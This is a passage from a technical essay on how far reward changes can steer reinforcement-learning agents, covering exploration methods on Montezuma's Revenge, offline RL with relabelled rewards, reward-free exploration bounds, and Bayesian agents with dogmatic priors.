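*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) maps the rooms known to a DQN-like agent after 50 million frames, with and without an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for visiting unfamiliar screens. Bellemare and colleagues write that most published agents average close to zero and "completely fail to explore most of the 24 rooms" on the first level, but those agents could still have reached two or three rooms. Their agent without the bonus also differs from the DQN that Turner and Tadepalli discuss. It uses a later variant, Double DQN, and learns partly from the total reward actually collected in each episode. They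 report that this change improved results even without a bonus.

Turner and Tadepalli's claim that there "isn't a single featurized reward function for which DQN visits other rooms" is therefore stronger than the evidence for it. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that DQN finds the key so rarely, or learns so little from finding it, that changing the item weights would seldom get the agent out of the room. For example, if the agent picked up the key in 10% of training runs, no choice of weights could raise its chance of leaving by more than 10 percentage points over training with no reward. This could be tested directly by training DQN under several settings of α and counting how often the agent picks up the key during training.

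### Rewards that training makes equal

DQN also limits what the weights can do in a way that better exploration would not fix. The version published in 2015 clips rewards before learning from them, capping positive rewards at 1 and negative rewards at −1 and leaving zero unchanged. This lets the same settings work on games with very different scoring scales.

Clipping removes most of the differences a designer might set between items' rewards. If a key is worth 1 and a sword 1,000, the learner receives 1 for either, and also 1 for finishing with all four items. When every weight is at least 1, reordering the weights does not change the learner's rewards, even if it visits every room. The clipped rewards then differ nowhere, so in the bound D is empty and h is zero.

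The learner still receives the sign of each weight, so the designer could discourage the agent from taking the key by giving the key a negative weight. Small weights also reach the learner unchanged. The designer can restore the differences between the weights by dividing them all by a number large enough that no inventory is worth more than 1.

Reward clipping can look just like a failure to explore, because in both cases the designer changes the reward weights and the agent behaves as before. The designer can distinguish them by checking the training record. An agent that has never received a non-zero reward has an exploration problem, but if it has often received a reward of exactly 1 for different items, the problem may be clipping.

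### Learning from a fixed dataset

An *offline* reinforcement learning algorithm does not explore, because it never acts in the environment while it learns. It learns from a fixed collection of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If a set D does not appear in the data, h is exactly zero, so the reward in D has no effect.

For states that do appear in the data, h is 1 and the bound sets no limit. We might expect a designer to be able to steer the policy by relabelling those rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that this often fails. They took standard datasets and replaced the rewards in three ways:

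- zero for every step;
- a random number between 0 and 1 for every step;
- the true reward with its sign reversed.

They then trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on the original and altered data, and judged the agents by how well they performed the true task. The tasks included three simulated walking or running robots, with five datasets each, and 15 manipulation tasks. For each combination on the robot tasks, they trained with ten random seeds and tested every final policy over 50 episodes.

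One of the robots, the hopper, is supposed to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Agents trained on the wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that had collected the data, and in some cases better than agents trained on the true reward. They also stayed upright longer. The random labels give agents some incentive to stay upright, since each extra step adds an average of 0.5 to the total reward, but the zero labels give none.

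Li and colleagues explain the result by combining a property of the algorithms with a property of the data. An offline algorithm can't check what happens after an action that the data does not contain, so most such algorithms are *pessimistic*: they assign a low value to actions that lead outside the data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, under some technical conditions, approximately solves this problem:

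maximise the labelled reward, subject to staying within the states and actions in the data.

They call the tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". Its effect depends on what the data contains. Recordings of the hopper stop when it falls, so a policy that stays within the data for a long time has to avoid falling. In one hopper dataset, the score of a recorded run is almost proportional to its length, and staying upright is already most of the task. (When training on the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final transitions of runs that had ended this way.)

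In a small grid world, the true reward is +1 for touching a key and −1 for touching lava. The recordings stop early whenever the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The learning algorithm subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of each action, where n is the number of times the data contains that action in that state. It also assumes the worst about what happens after a recording ends. The algorithm learned the same policy from all three sets of wrong rewards, and that policy reached the key, whereas an agent that only imitated the recorded actions failed.

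The manipulation tasks have a similar bias. Each dataset contained 110 attempts, ten from a scripted controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added. Successful attempts ended in a state that the algorithm could treat as lasting forever, while failures timed out after 500 steps. The two algorithms with proofs of pessimism, ATAC and PSPI, generally matched or beat imitation when trained on wrong rewards, even on goals that were not in the data. The exceptions were mostly tasks where they also did worse than imitation when trained on the true reward.

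The effect disappears when staying within the data is a poor indicator of doing the task well. For the halfcheetah, a running robot, every recorded run lasts 1,000 steps, so a run's length doesn't indicate how well the robot did. Agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that had collected the data or an imitator. In one halfcheetah dataset, where runs scored from 0 to nearly 100, the agents did worse as the reward labels moved further from the true reward.

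The results also depend on the algorithm. On datasets where longer runs scored higher, ATAC and PSPI generally did well with the wrong rewards, while IQL and CQL did so only sometimes. The decision transformer was mostly unaffected by the reward labels, possibly because it does not explicitly maximise reward.

The effect has a simpler cause when the data comes from an expert, because the agent can stay within the data only by acting like the expert. Li and colleagues note that Shin, Dragan and Brown had already reported good results from random and zero rewards on the same robot benchmark, and had suggested that imitation explained the results with expert data.

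Good performance after training on the right reward is therefore weak evidence that the reward did anything. Li and colleagues propose training on the wrong rewards as a check. They take the lowest true score among the three wrongly rewarded agents and compute

best possible score ÷ (best possible score − lowest score).

If the best possible score is 100 and the lowest is 80, the result is 5. If the lowest score reaches 100, the result is infinite, as happened with ATAC on the expert datasets for two of the robots. The higher the number, the less these changes to the reward can damage performance, and the less a designer can use them to steer the agent away from what the data already favours.

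That is convenient when the data favours what the designer wants. Li and colleagues warn that when it favours something else, even a correct reward will not produce the intended behaviour. Their example is social biases in the data, which they say relabelling with a different reward cannot easily correct.

Changing the data can work better. In a set of safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step with a safety cost and ran unmodified ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The agents did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, although they still did badly on one group of tasks, and Li and colleagues call the experiments preliminary.

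*Coverage*, meaning how much of the reachable environment the data includes, also determines how much the reward matters. Some of the hopper and walker datasets mix recordings from many different policies, so an agent can behave in many ways, good and bad, without leaving the data. On these datasets, agents trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained on the true one. With wider coverage, an agent can do better when trained on the right reward and worse when trained on a wrong one.

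## What better exploration changes: the record on Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better exploration means more retargetability. They start with DQN, then consider an imagined learner that can explore three more rooms, and then turn to Go-Explore. Published results on *Montezuma's Revenge* show how far real learners get, but the argument is about what happens when the item weights change. The step about the imagined learner also contains a mistake.

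### A learner that can explore four rooms

If the imagined learner stays in the first room, it can finish with nothing or with the key. If it leaves, it can also finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. Turner and Tadepalli assume all the weights are positive and different. They reason that a learner that stays must weight the key more than the sword, since otherwise it would leave to get the sword. Swapping the two weights should therefore make it leave.

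This overlooks the last inventory on their own list:

| Key weight | Sword weight | Key alone | Sword alone | Sword and key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |

As in the full level, having both items beats having only the key whenever both weights are positive. A learner that picks the best outcome it knows about therefore leaves the room under every positive weighting and finishes with the same two items. It still counts as retargetable out of the room, but only trivially, like the random Pac-Man agent, because none of these weightings makes it stay.

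The example works if the agent can finish with only one item. Turner and Tadepalli use single-item inventories in their proof about the whole level, and the same assumption repairs the argument here. With 5 on the key and 2 on the sword, the learner takes the key and stays. After the swap, it goes for the sword. This learner is both retargetable and steerable. (Negative weights would also help. At 5 for the key and −2 for the sword, the key alone is the best inventory, and after the swap the sword alone is.)

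The repaired learner has no overall tendency to leave, though. It never finds the torch or the amulet, so only the order of the key and sword weights matters, and the key ranks higher in half of the 24 orderings. The tendency grows as the learner finds more kinds of item outside the room:

| Kinds of item found outside | Orderings that favour leaving |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 24 |
| 1 | 12 of 24 |
| 2 | 16 of 24 |
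| 3 | 18 of 24 |

When getting more of one item means getting less of another, Turner and Tadepalli are right that more exploration gives a stronger tendency to leave. When the agent can carry everything, finding a single sword is enough to make it leave under all 24 orderings of the weights. Positive weights can steer an optimal agent only if there is a tradeoff between items. A time limit could create one, for example if 1,000 steps were enough to fetch the torch or the amulet but not both.

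### Bonuses for unfamiliar screens

Most attempts to get learners out of the first room have added an exploration bonus to the game's own reward. The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has visited a state. If *n* is the number of visits and β sets the size of the bonus, the agent receives

game reward + β/√n.

With β = 1, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. An agent that has spent a long time on the starting platform can earn more by going somewhere new, even if it has never scored a point.

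Plain counting doesn't work well on screen images, because two screens that differ by a few pixels count as different states and almost everything looks new. Bellemare and colleagues, whose maps of explored rooms came from such an agent, used a *pseudo-count* instead. A statistical model estimates the probability ρ of a screen, sees that screen once more, and gives a new estimate ρ′. If these estimates came from real counts, they would be N/n before and (N + 1)/(n + 1) after, where n is the total number of screens seen. Solving for N gives

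N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

A screen whose probability rises from 0.0100 to 0.0198 has a pseudo-count of about 1. The model also raises its estimates for similar screens, so a slightly different view of a familiar room gets a high pseudo-count and a small bonus.

*Random network distillation*, or RND, measures novelty without counting. It uses a neural network with fixed random weights to turn each screen into a list of numbers, and trains a second network to predict that list on the screens the agent visits. The bonus is the size of the prediction error, which is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks with training. One weakness is that random variation on the screen can keep the error high, so the agent keeps getting a large bonus for a noisy screen it has seen many times.

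Agent57, which DeepMind published in 2020, gives the agent a bonus for reaching screens that have been rare throughout training or are new in the current episode. It trains a family of policies that weight this bonus differently, and learns which of them to use. Carlson (2026), in *TopoExplore*, notes that this line of work took tens of billions of frames of play.

### Losing the way back

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) argue that these methods have trouble because they lose the ability to return to places they have already found. The paper describes two ways this happens.

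*Detachment* means the agent stops returning to a promising area. Suppose the agent explores a little of the left side of a maze and uses up the bonus there, then moves to the right side, where the bonus is still high. While it trains on the right, it may forget the route to the left. The states just beyond the point it reached on the left are still new, but the familiar path to them no longer gives a bonus, so the agent has no incentive to go back.

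*Derailment* means that an agent's exploratory moves stop it from returning to a place it has reached before. Suppose reaching a room takes 100 correct moves and any wrong move is fatal. If each move has a 10% chance of being replaced by a wrong one, the agent succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. Lowering that chance to 1% raises the success rate to 37%, but the agent then makes few exploratory moves after it arrives.

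Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive of places it has visited. It groups similar states into *cells*, for example by shrinking each screen to a small, coarse greyscale image. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, usually one it has seen less often. The default weight is 1/√(times seen + 1), much like a count-based bonus.
2. It returns to the stored state by restoring a saved copy of the game, without having to play its way there.
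3. It takes random actions for up to 100 steps, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that it moves in a consistent direction.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached a known cell by a route that scores higher or is shorter, it replaces the old route.

The archive prevents detachment, and restoring saved games prevents derailment. This search produces sequences of moves but no policy, and a fixed sequence fails if the game varies slightly, so a second phase trains a policy using the best sequences as demonstrations.

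By default, Go-Explore ignores reward when picking cells, so it would look for unfamiliar screens under any α. The item weights would affect only which route it keeps for each cell, which sequences it uses as demonstrations, and what the final policy learns. This supports Turner and Tadepalli's untested expectation that Go-Explore is highly retargetable.

An archive built with one set of weights may still be a poor starting point for another. In one version of Go-Explore for *Montezuma's Revenge*, Ecoffet and colleagues define a cell by the agent's level, room, position and keys. States with and without a sword can therefore share a cell, and Go-Explore keeps only one of them. If swords were worthless during the search, Go-Explore could discard a route that collected a sword in favor of a shorter route without one. The designer might then have to search again after raising the sword's weight.

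### Scores from 2018 to 2026

Ecoffet and colleagues report that Go-Explore's trained policies achieved a mean score of 43,791 with cells based only on the shrunken screen. The previous best under comparable test conditions was 11,618, and the average human score was 4,753. With cells based on rooms, positions and keys, the mean rose above 1.7 million, compared with a human record of 1.2 million, and the search found essentially every location in the game. A count-based method given the same information about the game scored only 12,240, so the information alone doesn't explain the improvement.

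More recently, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, introduced a search method called GowU. It runs many copies of the game in parallel, playing mostly random moves in each. When the player dies in one copy, GowU replaces that copy with a clone of the highest-scoring one, using RND's prediction error to break ties. Like Go-Explore, it then trains a policy on the sequences it found. They compare GowU with earlier methods that also use no hand-coded knowledge of the game, including MEME (the successor to Agent57) and BYOL-Hindsight (which gives a bonus for errors in predicting what the agent will see next).

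| Method | Year | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| RND | 2018 | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore | 2021 | 43,791 |
| MEME | 2022 | 9,429 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | 2023 | about 14,500 |
| GowU | 2026 | 196,312 |

All the scores come from tests in which the game randomly repeats the player's previous action a quarter of the time. The comparison is not entirely even, because Mhammedi and Cohan took the other methods' scores from the original papers, which used different amounts of training, and read the BYOL-Hindsight score off a graph. GowU's lead is still very large, since even the worst of its ten training runs averaged 130,501.

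GowU and this version of Go-Explore both need to restore saved games, which is easy in a simulator but usually impractical for a physical robot. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that uses a trained policy to return to each cell instead. It scored 97,728 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it still used the hand-coded cells.

Other recent work does without saved games. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, present Wayfarer, an agent that learns from a single continuous stream of play. It learns *options*, which are skills that run for many steps, such as crossing a room. It trains them on slowly changing features of what it sees and controls, without using the game's reward. A separate network learns from that reward when to use each option. Lintunen and Machado report the best results so far among single-stream agents on ten difficult Atari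 games, with some of the largest gains on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

With little training, the game is still hard for methods that rely on bonuses. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) tests a bonus based on learning progress, meant to stop agents from chasing random noise. An agent with this bonus began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. The paper's reimplementation of Never Give Up, a predecessor of Agent57, had not scored after 50 million steps.

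Wayfarer and Go-Explore also avoid DQN's reward clipping, which erases differences between item weights. Wayfarer compresses large values without making them equal, and Go-Explore rescales rewards automatically when it trains the final policy. With either method, a sword worth 1,000 would still count for more than a key worth 1.

### Finding a state is not enough

Better exploration raises the hitting probability h, but changing a reward has little effect unless the learner can return to the states where the reward changed and learn from what it finds there.

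Ecoffet and colleagues saw an agent fail at this in a simulated robotics task, in which an arm has to pick up an object and put it on a shelf. For comparison with Go-Explore, they trained an agent with a count-based bonus calculated from the same cells that Go-Explore used. The agent received the bonus for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which they attributed to derailment.

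Mhammedi and Cohan report that for every task they tried, training a policy on the sequences GowU had found took far more frames than finding them. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the sequences averaged 98,249 points and the trained policies scored about twice that, so training did much more than copy the sequences.

Faster exploration doesn't always raise the score either. Carlson added a term to Go-Explore that directs the search towards any room it has never entered but whose surroundings it has explored. In five of six paired runs on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the new version entered such a room 186,000 to 853,000 frames sooner. The final score did not change, because this situation is rare in the game.

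### Leaving the room without being steered

An exploration bonus can also get an agent out of the first room when the item weights have nothing to do with it. With a count-based bonus and item weights α, the agent is trained on

α · (items held) + β/√n.

If all four weights are zero, the agent can still earn more of the second term, the bonus, by finding new rooms. Turner and Tadepalli expect an agent with zero weights and no bonus to stay where it is.

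The bonus can also override the weights while it lasts. For example, the earlier agent that can finish with only one item has weights of 5 on the key and 2 on the sword. If the key screen is so familiar that its bonus is close to zero, and the sword screen has a bonus of 10/√n, then the sword screen is worth 2 + 10/√n, which is more than 5 until the agent has seen it 12 times. If training stops before then, the agent leaves although the weights favour staying. With longer training, the bonus shrinks and the weights determine its choice. An RND bonus that stays high because of random variation might keep drawing the agent away indefinitely.

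If an agent leaves in 95% of runs under every setting of the weights α, including all zeros, it explores well, but the weights do not control whether it leaves. The weights might still control which items it brings back. To find out, a researcher could train the same algorithm with the same bonus under several settings of α, including all zeros, and record the items the agent holds at the end.

All of these *Montezuma's Revenge* experiments measured the agent's score, and none varied the values of the four items. They show that better exploration finds more reward, but not that those values determine where the agent ends up. Researchers can change the game with *JAXtari* (2026), a modifiable version of the Atari games, which has settings that start the player with three swords or award extra points for killing an enemy with a sword.

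The robot-arm task comes closer to a test of steering. The arm can put the object on any of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors, and it earns a reward only for using the shelf the designer chose. We can describe this as a featurized reward with one feature per shelf, weighted 1 for the target and 0 for the others. The four possible targets then form a complete orbit. Ecoffet and colleagues trained Go-Explore on each target, and the robot put the object on the correct shelf in 99% of trials across the four.

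PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, was also tested without an exploration bonus and received no reward in a billion frames. If this holds for every target shelf, the choice of target cannot affect what PPO learns, so PPO, unlike Go-Explore, is not steerable on this task.

The experiment was designed to test exploration, however, and changing the target shelf changed both the reward and what Go-Explore's cells recorded. The cells recorded whether the object was on the target shelf and, for the two shelves with doors, the positions of the door and its latch, so the search had information about the target that did not come from the reward.

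## What it costs to explore enough for any reward

Go-Explore's search on the robot-arm task depended partly on which shelf the designer had picked. A designer who wants to choose the reward later, or change it often, needs exploration that works for any reward.

An agent starts at one end of a corridor 20 steps long and has two actions at each position. One moves it a step forward and the other sends it back to the start, but which action does which varies by position. An episode lasts 20 moves, so the agent reaches the end only if it gets every move right. Random play does this with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. After 100,000 episodes of random play, there is only a 9% chance that the agent has reached the end, so a reward placed there can have very little influence on training.

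An agent that records what each action did at each position does far better. In every episode, it goes to a position where it hasn't tried both actions and tries one it hasn't tried. There are 40 combinations of position and action, so it has a complete map after at most 40 episodes. It can then work out the best route for a reward at any position.

| Length of corridor | Random play: average episodes to reach the end | Keeping a record: most episodes needed for a full map |
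|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 40 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 80 |

### Exploring first and choosing the reward afterwards

The corridor is easy to map because each action always does the same thing. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, deal with environments where the same action can lead to different states by chance. Their method has an exploration phase, in which the agent acts without any reward, and a planning phase, in which it can no longer act. In the planning phase somebody supplies a reward function, and the algorithm has to compute a good policy for it from the recorded data. It works like this:

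1. For each state and each time step, the algorithm makes up a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time and 0 for everything else. It trains on this reward with EULER, an existing algorithm that explores efficiently, to get policies that reach the state about as often as possible. On arrival, these policies pick an action at random, so that the data covers every action.
2. The agent plays many episodes, each with one of these policies picked at random, and records what happens.
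3. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If the agent took an action 200 times in some state and landed in a particular next state 50 times, the estimate is 0.25.
4. Given a reward function, a standard planning method computes a policy from the estimates. The designer can repeat this step for any number of rewards without collecting new data.

Suppose there are S states, A actions and H steps in an episode, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. A policy is *ε-optimal* if its expected total reward is at most ε below the best possible. Jin and colleagues compare the number of episodes needed to find ε-optimal policies, leaving out constants and logarithms:

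| Task | Episodes |
|---|---|
| One reward, known in advance | H²SA/ε² |
| Every possible reward, any algorithm | at least H²S²A/ε² |
| Every possible reward, their algorithm | H⁵S²A/ε², plus a smaller term for very small ε |

Preparing for every reward therefore takes at least S times as many episodes as learning for one, where S is the number of states. In an environment with 1,000 states, that is at least 1,000 times as many.

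The extra factor comes from how much the agent has to estimate about each action. Suppose every action in some state leads at random to one of many other states. An agent maximising one known reward needs to estimate only the average reward that each action brings, but an agent preparing for any reward needs to estimate the probability of reaching each destination, because the designer might later reward any combination of them. Jin and colleagues prove their lower bound using an environment with many such states.

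By these formulas, reward-free exploration takes less experience than training separately for each reward only when there are at least about S different rewards. The 24 orderings of the four item weights in *Montezuma's Revenge* are far fewer than the game's states, so separate training should take less experience there. Jin and colleagues leave open whether reward-free exploration would need less experience if it only had to work for a short list of rewards fixed in advance.

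The formulas show how the amount of exploration needed grows, but they don't give a practical estimate of that amount. The "smaller term", S⁴AH⁷/ε, is smaller than the main one only if ε is below about 1/(S²H²), which is about six millionths for the 20-step corridor. Doubling the corridor's length multiplies the main term by about 128 and the other by about 2,000, but it multiplies the time random play needs by about a million.

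### States that the agent can ignore

Some states are so hard to reach that no agent could collect much data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state *significant* at level δ if some policy reaches it at a given time step with probability at least δ. They show that the agent can ignore states that don't meet this threshold.

Suppose the algorithm knows nothing about the insignificant states. There are at most S of them at each of the H steps. Any policy reaches each one with probability below δ, and the agent can earn at most H in what is left of the episode. The algorithm's ignorance therefore affects the expected reward of a policy by at most

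S × H × δ × H.

Jin and colleagues set δ to ε/(2SH²), which makes this ε/2.

Whether a state is significant depends on how often the best policy for reaching it gets there. Random play reaches the end of the corridor once in a million episodes, but the right sequence of moves reaches it every time, so the end is significant at every level and the algorithm has to cover it. The same is true of the sword in *Montezuma's Revenge* if the game is deterministic. Jin and colleagues guarantee that no policy visits a significant state and takes a given action there more than 2SAH times as often as this happens in the exploration data. The corridor has 21 states, so at least one recorded episode in 1,680 reaches the last move.

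The argument also depends on the cap on rewards. Without a cap, a state that the agent can reach only once in a million episodes would still matter if its reward were a million.

If the agent has an ε-optimal policy for every reward, the designer can steer it as far as the reward allows. When a new reward makes the old outcome more than ε worse than the best one, the new policy can't keep producing the old outcome. Smaller changes to the reward may have no effect. Even with an optimal agent, the designer can't select a compromise that no choice of reward weights makes best.

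### Features in place of states

A formula that contains S, the number of states, is useless for a video game, which has far more screens than an agent could visit. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) instead assumes a *linear* environment, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features of the state and action. During exploration, the algorithm estimates the uncertainty about each action from how well the data already covers its features, and uses this uncertainty as a temporary reward. What the agent learns in one state carries over to others with similar features, so it does not have to visit every state.

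*Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) studies a related model, in which the transition probabilities combine d known components with unknown weights. It proves that any reward-free algorithm for this model needs at least about H²d/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, a bound that does not depend on the number of states.

These results need more than a featurized reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the reward depends on only four item counts, but those counts don't determine what happens when the player jumps, so an agent that knew which counts mattered would still have to learn its way through the rooms. Even when the value of each action under an optimal policy is linear in the features, reward-free exploration can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with H, as random play does in the corridor, according to a proof cited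 in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*.

### Collecting data once and changing the reward

Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tried the two-phase idea with neural networks on simulated robots. In their framework, ExORL, an agent collects data without a task reward, the researchers label every recorded step with whatever reward they choose, and an offline algorithm learns a policy from the labelled data. They compared data from random actions and from eight exploration methods that seek out surprising outcomes, unfamiliar states or a variety of skills. The standard dataset had a million steps.

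Yarats and colleagues labelled the same data for a two-legged robot called Walker with rewards for standing, walking and running. This comes close to a direct test of steering, because only the reward changes. The resulting policies nearly solved standing and walking. Running was further from optimal and still fell short with ten million steps of data, by which point the gains were levelling off.

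Data from an agent trained on a single task was much less flexible than exploratory data. When data from an agent that had learned to stand was relabelled for other tasks, the policies trained on it did badly. Exploratory data gave an average improvement of 106% across four tasks: standing, walking, running and flipping. Similarly, data from a robot called Cheetah learning to run forwards did not help it learn to run backwards. Adding an exploration bonus to the forward-running reward did not solve this, because an agent that mostly runs forwards still sees few of the states that running backwards requires.

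But a modest amount of exploratory data was enough when Yarats and colleagues mixed it with task data, keeping the total size the same. When a quarter of the mixture was exploratory, one algorithm, TD3, did nearly as well on the new tasks as it did with exploratory data alone.

TD3, an ordinary algorithm with no built-in preference for staying close to the data, usually beat the specialised offline algorithms on exploratory data. A variant that tries to imitate the recorded actions did best on data from a single task but struggled with exploratory data. Copying the actions of an agent that had no task doesn't help an agent learn one. The variant's poor results on exploratory data fit Li and colleagues' finding that pessimistic algorithms can follow the data even when the reward favours other behaviour.

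More exploration sometimes produced worse data. In a task where a robot arm called Jaco has to reach a target, random actions produced better data than all eight exploration methods. Those methods had sent the arm to new places outside its workspace, where the experiment had no rewards. An agent that prepares for every reward spends some of its time on states that no one will ever want it to reach.

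### Coverage without the capacity to use it

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, separate the data from the learner in another way. They train agents that receive a goal, such as a position in a maze, as part of their input, so the designer can redirect a trained agent by giving it a new goal, without retraining. The agents learn from records of which states followed which, with no demonstrations. Deeper neural networks did much better at this, and Wang and colleagues asked whether this was because they explored more or learned more from the same experience.

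They trained three networks at once. A "collector" acted in the environment and stored everything it experienced. Two "learners", one deep and one shallow, never acted and trained only on the collector's data. The results were similar in all three environments they tested:

| Collector | Deep learner | Shallow learner |
|---|---|---|
| deep (for example, 32 layers) | good | much worse |
| shallow (for example, 4 layers) | poor | about equally poor |

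The deep learner could not compensate for the data a shallow collector gathered, and the shallow learner made poor use of data from a deep collector. Wang and colleagues conclude that coverage and learning capacity complement each other. The test does not fully isolate the effect of coverage, because a deep collector also succeeds more often, so its data contain more examples of success.

Learners can also reach goals somewhat beyond those they trained on. In another test, a four-legged robot trained only on goals at most 3 units from its starting point, then had to reach goals up to 6 units away around a wall. With 4-layer networks it reached only the nearest of these goals, while with 64-layer networks it sometimes reached the furthest, apparently by joining short routes into a longer one. But extra layers helped little on a separate benchmark of fixed datasets, where 4 layers often did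 best.

### Would an ideal agent explore this much?

In all of this work, the designer wants the agent to explore, and the agent has no reward to lose during the exploration phase. An agent that tries to maximize its total reward loses some whenever it tries an action that turns out badly. A *Bayesian* agent accounts for this loss when it chooses actions. It starts with a *prior*, a probability for each environment it might be in, updates these probabilities as it learns, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It therefore explores only when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it loses by exploring.

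Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a shop that chooses among a finite number of prices without knowing how well its product will sell at each one. He found that a shop following the optimal policy, with future profits discounted, is not in general certain to eventually learn everything about demand.

For example, suppose the seller knows that the old price earns an average of 0.5 per customer. At a new price, each sale earns 1, and the seller thinks it equally likely that 80% or 20% of customers will buy. The seller discounts earnings by a factor of 0.9 with each later customer. The seller tries the new price because it has the same expected earnings as the old one and also provides information. If the first two customers don't buy, the probability that 80% would buy falls to 1/17.

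Let p be that probability. Even if one more trial would settle the question for good, it would be worth at most

(0.6p − 0.3) + 9 × 0.3p = 3.3p − 0.3

more than going back to the old price. The bracket is the gain or loss on the next customer, and the rest is the discounted benefit of using the better price from then on. The total is negative whenever p is below 1/11, so the seller goes back to the old price. The old price provides no new information about the new one, so the seller never tries it again. If the new price is in fact the better one, the first two customers both walk away with probability 4%. An optimal seller therefore gives up the better price for good in at least 4% of cases.

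A more patient seller makes this mistake less often. With a discount factor of 0.99, the seller is sure to stop only when p falls below 1/101. That takes four refusals in a row at the start, which happens 0.16% of the time. But the chance never falls to zero for any fixed discount factor below 1.

### Priors that forbid exploration

The seller in this example stops because of bad luck. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a Bayesian agent with a bad prior might never explore at all. Its main example is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter proposed in 2000 and that no computer could run exactly. AIXI gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, then acts optimally given those beliefs.

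For any computable policy π, such as "always go left", Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI follow π. They start with an ordinary prior and add an environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. If the agent ever deviates, it gets zero reward forever. The new prior weights ν and the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number.

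As long as the agent follows π, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent stays 99% sure that deviating would bring permanent punishment. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the most it can expect from deviating is

ε/(1 + ε) ≈ 0.0099.

The agent will follow π if it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. By Theorem 7, the same holds for any computable π and any threshold ε above zero.

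A designer could not steer this agent by making an unexplored action more rewarding, because the agent would never try the action and discover the change. The hitting probability is zero, even though the agent is acting optimally by its own beliefs. The designer could get it to depart from π only by reducing the expected reward from following π almost to zero, so that the agent risks little by trying something else. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent rewarded for each bit it predicts correctly in a sequence. If π predicts only every third bit correctly, a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI do the same, which is worse than guessing at random.

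Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but point out that no accepted definition of a natural one exists. AIXI's prior gives simpler programs more weight, so it depends on the choice of programming language, and attempts to single out a neutral language have failed. The problem is not limited to the prior they construct. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) starts from any Bayesian mixture of these environments and pairs each environment with a copy that punishes deviation. Giving the copies much more weight has the same effect.

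The result depends on the agent believing that a mistake could be permanent. If the agent only considers *ergodic* environments, those in which it can always get back to any state, and becomes increasingly far-sighted, the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best possible one. In prediction tasks, an agent that maximizes only its next reward is also safe from dogmatic priors, because it ignores the threat of later punishment.

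Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal given its beliefs. With *Thompson sampling*, for example, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that were the true one, and then picks again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends this to alleviate the problem. But Leike and Hutter warn that guaranteed learning takes too much exploration. BayesExp, an agent with such a guarantee, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

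### The danger of trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a formal version of this warning. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward converges to the best it could get from its current position. This standard is weaker than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it by getting as much reward as the trap allows. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that meets the standard for a limited planning horizon by exploring more when it expects to learn more.

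Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated". They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could not lose every means of destroying itself without also losing a great deal of its other abilities.

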